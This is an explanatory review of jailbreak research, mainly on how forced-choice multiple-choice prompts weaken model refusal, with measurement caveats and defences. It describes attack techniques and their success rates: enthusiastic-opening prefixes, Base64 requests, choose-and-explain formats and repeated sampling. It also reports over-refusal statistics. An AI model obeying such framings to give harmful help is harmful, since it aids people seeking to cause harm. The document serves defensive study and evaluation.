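# Defences against multiple-choice, structured and multi-turn jailbreaks, and how well they have been tested

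## How models refuse, and how a defence is measured

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI chat model to give help it was trained to refuse. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with things such as fraud, violence and weapons, and they usually do refuse when a user asks outright. The same model may comply if the user recasts the request as a multiple-choice question, asks for the answer as a table or a data record, or builds up to the request over several messages.

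Researchers have proposed many defences against jailbreaks and often report very low rates of successful attacks against them. To judge these rates, a reader needs to know roughly how a model learns to refuse and what testers count.

### Learning to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which gives it no particular habit of refusing. Developers add the habit by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and training makes each token of that response more probable. If some of the examples pair harmful prompts with refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough to get safe responses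 to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Developers usually train the model on preferences next. People, or another model following written rules, compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses. Reinforcement learning then makes the chat model more likely to give high-scoring responses. A refusal should score well when the prompt is harmful and badly when it is harmless.

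How a model refuses depends largely on what its training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally taught its models to judge from the prompt whether the user meant harm, and then either to comply fully or to refuse outright. This made their behaviour brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to a tersely worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same figures. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness and multiplied the two scores, so a plainly unsafe answer earned nothing however useful it was. In a controlled comparison, this made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on openly malicious ones about the same. A reward based on the answer should depend less on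 how a user words or formats the question, although the model still learns only from the kinds of prompt in its training.

Refusal may also be learned only shallowly. A refusal is nearly the same short text whatever the prompt was, and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) likens learning it to fitting an outlier, a special case that the model picks up quickly and loses just as easily when fine-tuned again. A jailbreak changes only the prompt, so this work on fine-tuning is only suggestive here. Changing the training method does not obviously solve the problem. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three mid-sized open models to refuse by three different methods. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected by developers with small edits, but no method achieved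 all three.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The usual explanations of why jailbreaks work come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A chat model learns to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the safety training. Wei and colleagues call this *competing objectives*. In one attack, they told the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless in itself, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation.

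Their other explanation is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never touched. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read these requests but had probably never been trained on an example of refusing one. The researchers also listed unusual output formats, such as the data format JSON, among the things safety training was likely to miss.

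Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful prompts, drawn mainly from red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) at OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the unaltered prompts. It answered 22% with the enthusiastic opening, but only 6% when a plain greeting replaced that opening, which is decent evidence that the wording of the opening caused the increase. The Base64 attack succeeded on 34%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not interpret Base64, so it gave almost no harmful answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that a more capable model can have more ways to fail.

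These models date from 2023, so the specific numbers are out of date. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the companies' training data, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. Their ideas are still in use, though. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on them, and uses mismatched generalisation to argue that attacks a model resists individually may work in combination. One of the 2023 results is relevant to almost every defence. Anthropic's Claude v1.3, apparently trained against harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack in the test, but it also refused a harmless role-play request and remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

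### One request in three forms

A harmless example illustrates the two families of attack discussed here. Suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant and tells it never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. If a customer asks openly who the murderer is, the assistant politely refuses.

Another customer asks whether the butler, the doctor, the niece or the gardener did it, and wants a single letter in reply. This is a forced-choice prompt, a multiple-choice question with no option to refuse. It is one kind of structured prompt, a prompt that fixes the form of the answer, such as a letter, table, list or data record. A third customer asks about the doctor's alibi, then the niece's, then which alibi is disproved in the last chapter. This is a multi-turn attack, which spreads or develops the request over several messages, none of which has to look like the forbidden question.

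Both of Wei and colleagues' explanations could apply to a forced choice. The instruction to answer with a letter conflicts with the safety rule, and safety training may have contained few questions in that form. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that refusal is a natural reply in open conversation, whereas a list of options changes the model's task from deciding whether to answer to choosing the best answer. They found that harmful requests succeeded much more often in this form on most of the models they tested, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) traces a similar effect inside the model. For multi-turn conversations, limited training coverage is the more likely explanation, if safety training consists mostly of single requests. In 2023, Wei and colleagues left open how effective multi-round attacks are.

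### Where a defence can act

The most obvious defence is to change the model's training. A developer can add harmful requests in the format the attack uses, or whole conversations that drift towards harm, together with the refusals the model should have given. Only someone who can change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can do this.

A business that builds a product on somebody else's model has fewer options, but it controls the text around the user's message. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) and often the question template. It can tell the model to check for harm before answering, or add a "decline to answer" option to every multiple-choice question.

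The decoder then picks each token from the model's probabilities, and a defence here can steer the choice towards safer text. However, under constrained decoding the server blocks every token that would break a required output format. If the format has no room for a refusal, the model cannot write one, even when a refusal is its most probable response.

Finally, a developer or deployer can add a monitor, which is a classifier or model separate from the one that answers, to read the traffic and block it if needed. Monitors differ in observation scope, or how much of the traffic they read at once. One that reads each message alone would let through every question the third bookshop customer asked. Wei and colleagues argued that a monitor has to match the main model in ability, since a filter that cannot read Base64 would miss a request written in it.

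Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, use a finer division of six stages and compare defences at three of them. The best arrangement of prompt changes cut the success of five representative attacks by 30.5% on average, the best set of output monitors by 87.6%, and the best set of input monitors by 95.4%. They tested only single-message attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, so the ranking may not hold for multi-turn attacks.

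### What an attack success rate leaves out

Almost every result in this field is an attack success rate (ASR), the number of harmful requests for which the attack obtained help divided by the number of requests in the test. A judge, human or automated, decides whether a response counts as help. This definition leaves much unspecified, as the invented numbers below show. All four tests use the same 100 harmful requests.

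| Model | Attempts per request | What the judge counts as success | Successes | ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Usable instructions | 5 | 5% | 2% |
| A | 10 | Usable instructions | 40 | 40% | 2% |
| A | 1 | Any relevant information | 15 | 15% | 2% |
| B | 1 | Usable instructions | 1 | 1% | 45% |

Model A is the same in all three of its rows. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found published comparisons that overlook this. In one, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack had 392 sampled responses per request and the older one had only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working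 at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that makes its output more random, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best elaborate attack in an earlier study had reached 88%, under a slightly different judge.

A reader also cannot calculate a ten-attempt figure from a one-attempt figure alone. Model A's 5% could mean that every request has a small chance of working, or that five requests out of 100 always work and the rest never do. In the second case, the rate stays at 5% however many times the attacker tries.

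One of the two problems with the judge is its rule for what counts as a successful attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partly successful attack as a success when it reduces human labels to yes or no. Chen and colleagues report two rates for the same responses, and the stricter rate counts only responses that give concrete steps or information that would make the harm substantially easier. Neither rate counts a bare option letter, which matters for multiple-choice attacks because the letter may be the model's whole response.

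The other problem is that judges make mistakes. The expected ASR equals the true success rate times the share of successful attacks the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failed attacks it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge's mix of misses and false alarms differs between the systems, the measured ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other. Repeated attempts make false alarms a bigger problem, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag at least one of 100 such responses about 63% of the time.

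*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks. False alarms most inflated the measured success of attacks that sample many responses and keep the most promising. The people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. These cases were harder to judge than those in ordinary use, so the near-chance result should not be generalised to all automated judging.

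Model B in the table has the lowest ASR but would be close to useless, because it turns away nearly half of its legitimate users. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it can't be inferred from the ASR. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation between a model's over-refusal and its compliance with harmful requests. A yes-or-no count of refusals also misses partial help. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biological research prompts and found that half of them gave partial help with dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses).

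Over-refusal comes partly from the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models refused far fewer harmless requests when developers balanced the refusals with harmless examples that shared the innocent wording of the harmful ones, rather than with generic instructions. Monitors also reject some harmless prompts. Luo and Han's most protective combination stopped every attack that had worked on GPT-5.4-mini, but it rejected 7.6% of 250 harmless prompts, none of which the undefended model had rejected. A lighter pair of input monitors rejected only 1.2% and cut attack success by about 90%.

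Even a test that reports all of this may use the wrong attacks. A static test uses attacks written before the defence was in place or without regard to it. Luo and Han, for example, chose attacks that worked well on undefended models. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence, or watches how it reacts, and changes the attack accordingly. The difference can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences adaptively and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

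## Why multiple-choice prompts weaken refusal

A harmful forced-choice prompt states a harmful aim openly and lists harmful ways of achieving it as options. It differs from a direct request only in the form of the answer, which may be a single letter. Chen and colleagues call the result a task-structural alignment failure, meaning that the structure of the task changes how safely the model behaves even though the harmful intent stays the same.

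A forced choice therefore differs from jailbreaks that disguise a request. A cipher or an encoding such as Base64 hides the words, and role play gives them an innocent-looking purpose, so the model may fail to recognise the harm. This does not explain forced choice well, because the same model usually refuses the same question without the options. A monitor can read the question in the prompt without decoding it, but if it reads only the response, it may have just a single letter to judge.

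### How far refusal falls

Chen and colleagues wrote 300 harmful items, 60 in each of five categories: public disorder, deception of institutions, violence, property crime and fraud, and invasion of privacy. Each item has a how-to question and four harmful options. Annotators wrote the items in Chinese, and the team translated them into English and had native speakers proofread them.

The researchers tested every item on 14 models in seven formats. They ran Qwen3-8B both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 15 settings. The table gives the average severe ASR, the stricter of their two rates, across these settings. The figures for the middle formats come from adding up the counts they publish for each harm category.

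| What the prompt contains | Chinese items | English items |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| The question and the options | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| The same, with a multiple-choice label | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| A request to choose an option | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| A request to choose and explain | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| A further request for a procedure | 33.4% | 47.6% |
| A further request for a better method | 31.6% | 44.1% |

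Listing the options without asking for a choice raised the rate only slightly in absolute terms. Most of the increase came as the prompt asked for a choice more explicitly. The rate then fell when the prompt also demanded a procedure, sharply for some models. On the Chinese items, the broader ASR of Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 78.0% to 6.0%. A demand for a procedure may look more like the harmful requests in safety training, but the experiment did not test this. The formats differ in both how firmly they demand a choice and how much they ask the model to write, so their effects can't be separated using this table.

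The instructions to the automated judge, GPT-4o, define "severe" more loosely than the researchers do, because they also accept a logical reason in support of the harmful option. A format that asks for reasons will therefore turn most choices into severe successes, and over 90% of the successes in the choose-and-explain format counted as severe. However, people who applied the stricter definition to 300 responses agreed with the judge on 92.7% of them. The attacker also supplies the four harmful methods, so the model adds only a preference and an explanation, which may help the attacker less than a full answer to the open question.

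The models vary widely around this average. The next table gives the highest ASR that each of five models reached in any format. It uses the broader rate, which also counts responses that merely prefer or justify a harmful option. The three columns on the right are for additional Chinese items, 300 written by each of three models.

| Model under test | Human-written, Chinese | Human-written, English | From Gemini 2.5 Flash | From Qwen3-Max | From GPT-5 |
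|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4.3% | 12.0% | 49.3% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.7% | 4.7% | 57.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 34.3% | 85.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 65.7% | 66.0% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.3% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost always refused the human-written items, while DeepSeek V3.2 complied with most of them. DeepSeek did so even though it had answered none of the Chinese questions when they were asked without answer options. Some small open models refused less often to begin with. Mistral 7B, for example, answered 39.7% of the Chinese questions even without answer options. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

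The much higher rates on model-written items are harder to interpret. Claude belongs to a different family from all three question writers, so a model's weakness to its own style of writing can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger writers produce items closer to the boundary of what a model will refuse. The items may also be less plainly harmful. Averaged over the 15 settings, models answered 5% of the human-written Chinese questions in open form, but 14% to 21% of the model-written ones. The researchers did not calculate severe ASR for the model-written items. They treat these items as a stress test and do not base their main conclusions on them, which seems right.

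A small comparison suggests that the choose-and-explain format is effective for how little effort it takes. On Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per English item, it succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 37.7% for a well-known role-play prompt and 25.7% for an attack called GCG. GCG normally searches for an effective string of characters, but the test did not allow this, so the result understates what GCG can do.

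### What the harmful options contribute

Chen and colleagues ran ablations on GPT-4o with the Chinese items, removing one part of the prompt at a time to see which mattered most. The full choose-and-explain format had an ASR of 31.0%. Removing the request for an explanation lowered the rate only to 30.0%, while removing the options lowered it to 8.7%, still well above the 1.0% for the plain question. The researchers concluded that the harmful options contribute more than the pressure to explain.

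The 30.0% is puzzling because that version of the prompt told GPT-4o to give only the option, and under the study's own rules a bare letter does not count as a success. Either GPT-4o often wrote more than a letter, or the judges counted the choice itself. If they counted the choice, the test shows that GPT-4o chooses about as often when it doesn't have to explain, but not that it gives as much help.

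The 8.7% figure has a different weakness. Removing the options also removes the task of choosing, so either change could explain the result. To separate the two, a control experiment kept the harmful question and the format but replaced the four options with harmless, plausible ones. Across four models and both languages, severe ASR fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to between 0.0% and 2.0%, although the models still usually picked an option.

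This is good evidence that the format alone does not make a model produce harmful material on its own, but much weaker evidence about whether the format weakens refusal. A model that picks a harmless option and explains it has endorsed nothing harmful, so severe ASR will be low either way. The models still answered a harmful question. The format may have suppressed refusal while the original options merely supplied the harm, or the models may have sensibly chosen a harmless option instead of refusing. Severe ASR cannot distinguish these explanations, and a count of outright refusals under both sets of options would be more useful.

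The content of the options influences which one a model picks. When the researchers shuffled the options, GPT-4o chose the same option again in 66.7% of the cases where it complied both times. Chance would give 25%, and a fixed preference for one letter would not produce a rate this high.

A model may pick an option without rating it as a good answer. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) tested models on questions with only incorrect options and proposed that they choose the one they rate least wrong. A model that works this way could compare four harmful options without assessing whether to answer the question.

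In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) studied the same habit more extensively. They gave models questions with two wrong options and told them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct answer anyway. On simple addition, GPT-4o never passed, and Llama 3.1 405B passed 42.5% of the time. Alignment sometimes lowered the pass rate. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time and its aligned version 16%. But DeepSeekMath's pass rate rose in the last stage of training, from 12% after instruction tuning to 100% after preference training.

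Later papers describe these findings in ways that seem to conflict because they refer to different experiments. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* cites them as evidence that aligned models fail to abstain when every option is invalid, as happened on arithmetic and knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues cite them as evidence that models mostly refuse, as they did on a set of 50 safety questions. There, GPT-4o rejected both options 88% of the time, GPT-4o mini 80% and Llama 3.1 405B 96%. These rates fell to 68%, 60% and 82% when the prompt required a choice.

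Even the safety questions are harmless requests. One, for example, asks how to dispose of used motor oil and offers two irresponsible methods. Rejecting both helps the user more than choosing one, so the safe response is also the helpful one. In Chen and colleagues' items, helpfulness and safety conflict because a harmful option does answer the question. This may also be why reasoning helped more in one case than the other. Góral and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning greatly improved performance on wrong arithmetic options. With Chen and colleagues' harmful items, reasoning lowered the peak ASR of Qwen3-8B from 96.0% to 86.7% in Chinese and did not lower it in English.

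### What happens inside the model

All of these experiments look only at what the models output. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examines the internal computation of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. It uses WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to measure hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones.

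The researchers also made an open-ended version of each question by removing the options, and sampled eight or ten answers to it from each model. Llama refused in about 10% of its responses and Qwen in about 1%, but Llama refused some questions most of the time. In multiple-choice form, with a system prompt that demanded a single letter, the models almost never refused. They also answered the often-refused questions correctly about as often as the rest, so they had the knowledge that they withheld in the open-ended form.

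To see when each decision forms, the researchers used a *tuned lens*. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and only the last produces the actual probabilities for the next token. A tuned lens is trained to estimate those probabilities from the model's state at an earlier layer. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply in layers 15 to 18 of Llama and 22 to 25 of Qwen, whether or not the model tended to refuse the open version. The probability of a refusal stayed near zero throughout. For open questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from around layer 11. The researchers tracked refusal mainly through the token "I", as in "I can't", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other responses.

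The next measurement concerns the *refusal direction*. At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a vector. The researchers averaged these vectors over prompts that the model refused and over prompts that it answered, and subtracted:

refusal direction = mean activation on refused prompts − mean activation on answered prompts

They then calculated the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation on each WMDP question. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. At layer 11 of Llama, the questions that the model usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form but about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Harmless control prompts scored about 0.03, so almost all of the difference between hazardous and harmless prompts had disappeared. Even the open-ended scores were low compared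 with 0.34 for a reference set of clearly harmful prompts. In Qwen, the pattern was weak and the samples were small.

These two measurements are correlations, so the researchers also tested for a causal effect by disabling the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of "I" rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Disabling ten randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed very little.

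This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the intervention restored only a little refusal. The correct letter was still more than ten times as likely as "I" afterwards. Some increase was also inevitable, because token probabilities must add up to one, so a fall in one raises others. Removing random heads does not rule out this explanation, because it freed hardly any probability. Refusal did not return in Qwen, or in either model under the system prompt that demands a single letter.

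In Llama, the emerging letter can't have weakened the refusal signal, because the signal is already weak at layer 11 and the letter doesn't emerge until layers 15 to 18. The disabled heads are later still, at about layers 24 to 31. More likely, the model's reading of the prompt affects both the signal and the letter, and the later heads then strengthen the letter.

### The options or the instruction?

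*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* also tested which part of the prompt triggers this, using 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. With the question and options alone, the probability of "I" was about 0.5. Adding a sentence that introduced the task as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52, while adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05. Three different wordings gave similar results, and it made no difference whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. The researchers concluded that the instruction is the trigger.

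Chen and colleagues give more weight to the harmful options as an explanation. The disagreement comes partly from differences between the experiments. Their items ask for help with a harmful act and have no correct answer, whereas WMDP items are exam questions that have one. They judge whole responses from 14 models, some of them very capable, while the internal study measures the probability of the first token in two small models. An instruction to begin with an option's letter will lower the probability of "I" as that token almost by definition. The result still means something, since a model could disobey and refuse, but this way of measuring favours the instruction as an explanation.

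Chen and colleagues' data partly support both accounts. On the human-written Chinese items, adding the options with no instruction to choose raised the average ASR only from 5% to 9%, while explicit requests to choose and explain brought it to 56%, which fits the instruction account. On the items that GPT-5 wrote, the options alone raised the average from 17% to about 90%, which fits the other account. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 5.3% to 91.3% on these items with the options alone. A lettered list under a question may be an implicit request to choose, but it isn't an instruction to answer with one letter.

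Their results for GPT-4o are also a rough test of the letter instruction itself. On the Chinese items, ASR was 21.7% when the prompt asked the model to choose without limiting the form of the reply, and 30.0% when it allowed only the option. The restriction seems to have raised ASR, but by much less than in Llama, and the doubt about how the judges treated bare letters applies here too.

Góral and colleagues provide evidence that the instruction has an effect, using questions unrelated to harm. In one of their tests, a model told to reply only with A or B noticed just 9% of the time that both options were wrong. Given the same options without that constraint, it noticed 84% of the time.

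The harmful options and the instruction to choose probably both weaken refusal. The options give the model something harmful to endorse, and the instruction makes choosing more likely than refusing. How much each contributes probably depends on the model and on how harmful the question looks.

An experiment could settle this by varying the options and the instruction independently. The same models would receive the same harmful questions with harmful options, harmless options and no options. Each version would come with no instruction, a request to answer freely, or a demand for a single letter (or a single word where there are no options). Judges would record refusals separately from harmful help. If the instruction is what matters, refusals should largely disappear under the demand for a single letter or word, whatever the options contain, and survive when the model can answer freely. If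 the harmful options matter more, refusals should drop whenever those options appear, even without an instruction. The experiment would need both large and small models. For WMDP-style questions, it would also need to count a correct letter as information, because a letter can reveal the answer without explanation.

The answer matters in practice because a business that writes its own question template can easily remove a letter-only instruction, but can't stop users from typing harmful options. Chen and colleagues also tried several remedies. One of them, adding an option to refuse, greatly reduced ASR in most of the models they tested it on.

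### What a multiple-choice safety score measures

Researchers often use multiple-choice questions to measure safety because a program can mark the answers easily and consistently. A WMDP score measures whether a model can pick out the correct answer to a hazardous question. This is useful for judging what a model knows, for instance after a developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model would share that knowledge with someone who asked. The two models in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* scored about as well on questions they often refused as on questions they never refused.

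Other benchmarks ask a model to recognise the safe or unbiased answer. *SG-Bench* (2024) was an early attempt to compare this ability with actual behaviour. It tested models on open-ended harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and on recognition tasks, where they answered multiple-choice questions or judged whether something was safe. According to the summary in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), most models did worse on the recognition tasks than on the open-ended ones. A model may therefore reliably refuse harmful requests and still be poor at picking the safe option in a test.

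Gringras measured the effect of format more directly by giving five models the same 220 questions with and without options. Removing the options raised the measured safety score by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. On general knowledge, it lowered the score by 9.2 points. The best-scoring model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 with options to Claude Opus 4.6 without them.

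These results show that multiple-choice and open-ended scores are not interchangeable, even when the questions are the same, but they do not show that multiple choice makes models less safe. A program extracted the letter from the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras attributes the gaps to the whole method of measurement, not to a change in the underlying model. None of the 220 questions was a harmful request. The results are therefore weak support for the claim that a forced choice suppresses refusal, although *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* cites them alongside more direct evidence.

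To measure refusal, a safety evaluation needs both open-ended harmful requests and forced-choice versions of them, scored by the same judge using the same definition of success. Evaluators also need to check what the model actually receives. Gringras tested a *map-reduce* arrangement, in which a model splits a task into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the results. Half of a sample of 150 original prompts contained answer options, but at any one position, at most five of the separate calls included them, so the model was answering most parts of the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones.

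## Refusal options, safety instructions and format-aware training

If a forced choice weakens refusal partly because the prompt leaves no room for one, the simplest remedy is to add a refusal to the answer options. Chen and colleagues tested this remedy, a safety instruction in the system prompt, and fine-tuning on harmful multiple-choice questions. Each worked very well on at least one model, but they differ in who can use them and how much testing supports them.

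### Adding an option to refuse

The researchers added a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", to their 300 English items in the choose-and-explain format. They left the question and the four harmful options unchanged. The table gives the ASR with and without the extra option, using the broader of the study's two rates.

| Model | Four harmful options | With an option to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
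| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

DeepSeek V3.2 went from complying with nearly every item to complying with 20 of 300. It could evidently identify the items as harmful, since it otherwise had little reason to pick the refusal. The instruction was to pick the "most likely" option, and a refusal is not literally a likely answer to a how-to question, so the models that chose it probably treated it as permission to decline.

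Llama 3.1 8B hardly used this permission. It picked the refusal option in 2.0% of cases, refused in its own words in 33.3%, and complied in 64.7%. Without the option, it failed to comply in 30% of cases, so adding the option lowered compliance by only about five points, which could be chance on 300 items. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remedy works for high-capability models. That may be true, but Llama was the only small model in this test, so its failure could also come from something specific to Llama. Anyone deploying a small open model should test the remedy on that model before relying on it.

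The published results for this remedy cover only attack success, not how often a model picks the refusal when the question is harmless. That matters for quizzes and surveys, where a model might pick the refusal just because a question is difficult. The researchers also tried only one wording of the refusal, always as the last option. Models can be sensitive to an option's position and label, so a refusal placed first or phrased differently might work better or worse.

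A refusal option protects only where the deployer writes the question template. An exam tutor or content-moderation tool often inserts a user's text into a fixed question, so its deployer can include "unsafe", "refuse" or "send to a human reviewer" among the answers, as Chen and colleagues recommend. In an open chat, the attacker writes the whole question and can leave the option out. A deployer could automatically add a refusal option to every message that looks like a multiple-choice question, but this defence would depend on software recognising every way of writing one.

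Even a deployer who writes the template has to check that the refusal option reaches the model. A map-reduce setup could drop it along with the other answer options, and Gringras recommends checking whether cues about the response format reach every call.

A model may also learn to decline only when the prompt gives it that option. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem with unanswerable questions. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from all test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. These questions were not harmful, so the comparison with jailbreaks is loose. Still, a developer who trains a model on templates that always contain a refusal option should check that it can refuse without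 one.

### A safety instruction in the system prompt

Chen and colleagues' second remedy was a short system prompt, which left the user's message unchanged. It described GPT-4o as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and told it to put safety and ethics first. On the English choose-and-explain items, ASR fell from 34.3% to 1.3%, the same rate as with the refusal option.

This kind of instruction, or safety preamble, has a clear advantage over a refusal option because the deployer controls the system prompt even when the attacker writes the entire question. The preamble can therefore protect an open chat. However, the researchers reported results only for GPT-4o, which also responded well to the refusal option. Testing the preamble on Llama 3.1 8B, where a remedy is most needed, would have been more informative.

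The preamble might not help Llama much. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced Llama's tendency to refuse by the same amount whether it came from the system prompt or the user. If the model gives the system prompt no special weight, a safety instruction there may not override a user's demand for an answer. This is an inference from a different experiment, and a direct test would require few resources.

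Telling a model to put safety first could also make it refuse more harmless requests, and the study did not report how often models refused harmless questions when given the preamble. Gringras points out that developers cannot mark an instruction as safety-critical to prevent the surrounding software from overriding it. A preamble that works in a single chat may therefore be missing from some calls in a system that passes a task between several.

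### The fine-tuning pilot

Changing the model itself would protect it no matter who writes the question. Format-aware refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests in a given format, each paired with a refusal, usually along with harmless requests in the same format. Chen and colleagues ran a small pilot of this training on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the refusal option had barely helped. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces the computation needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

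The researchers first trained the model only on harmful questions and refusals. It then refused ordinary multiple-choice questions as well, though they do not say how often. The model had apparently learned to refuse the format rather than harmful requests. For the next run, they combined 210 harmful items and their refusals with 210 harmless questions in the same choose-and-explain format. They tested the resulting model on 60 harmful items in Chinese and 60 harmless questions, none of which were in the training data.

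| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on 60 harmful items | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct answers to 60 harmless questions | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Refusals of 60 harmless questions | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This result is encouraging for only 420 training examples, especially on a model that mostly did not refuse even when explicitly invited to. Accuracy rose by only four questions, which is probably not a real improvement. The 60 harmful items may also have been slightly easier to refuse than average, because the untrained model complied with 65.0% of them but with 78.0% of the full Chinese set in the same format.

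It is less clear whether the model learned to recognise harm. The harmful items asked how to do something and had no correct answer, while the harmless ones were scored for accuracy and so did have correct answers. If most of the harmless items were ordinary exam questions, the model could have separated the two groups by type of question, without recognising harm. A better test would use harmless how-to questions, some of them on alarming-sounding subjects, with several reasonable methods as options. Going by *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, such questions would also make good training data, since they share the innocent wording of the harmful ones.

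### What zero out of 60 can show

An ASR of 0.0% on 60 items doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each item independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A common way to bound *p* is to find the value at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The pilot is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.9%, using a one-sided 95% bound. At that rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 ≈ 63% chance of at least one success. Larger tests with no successes would rule out much more:

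| Items tested, with no successes | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

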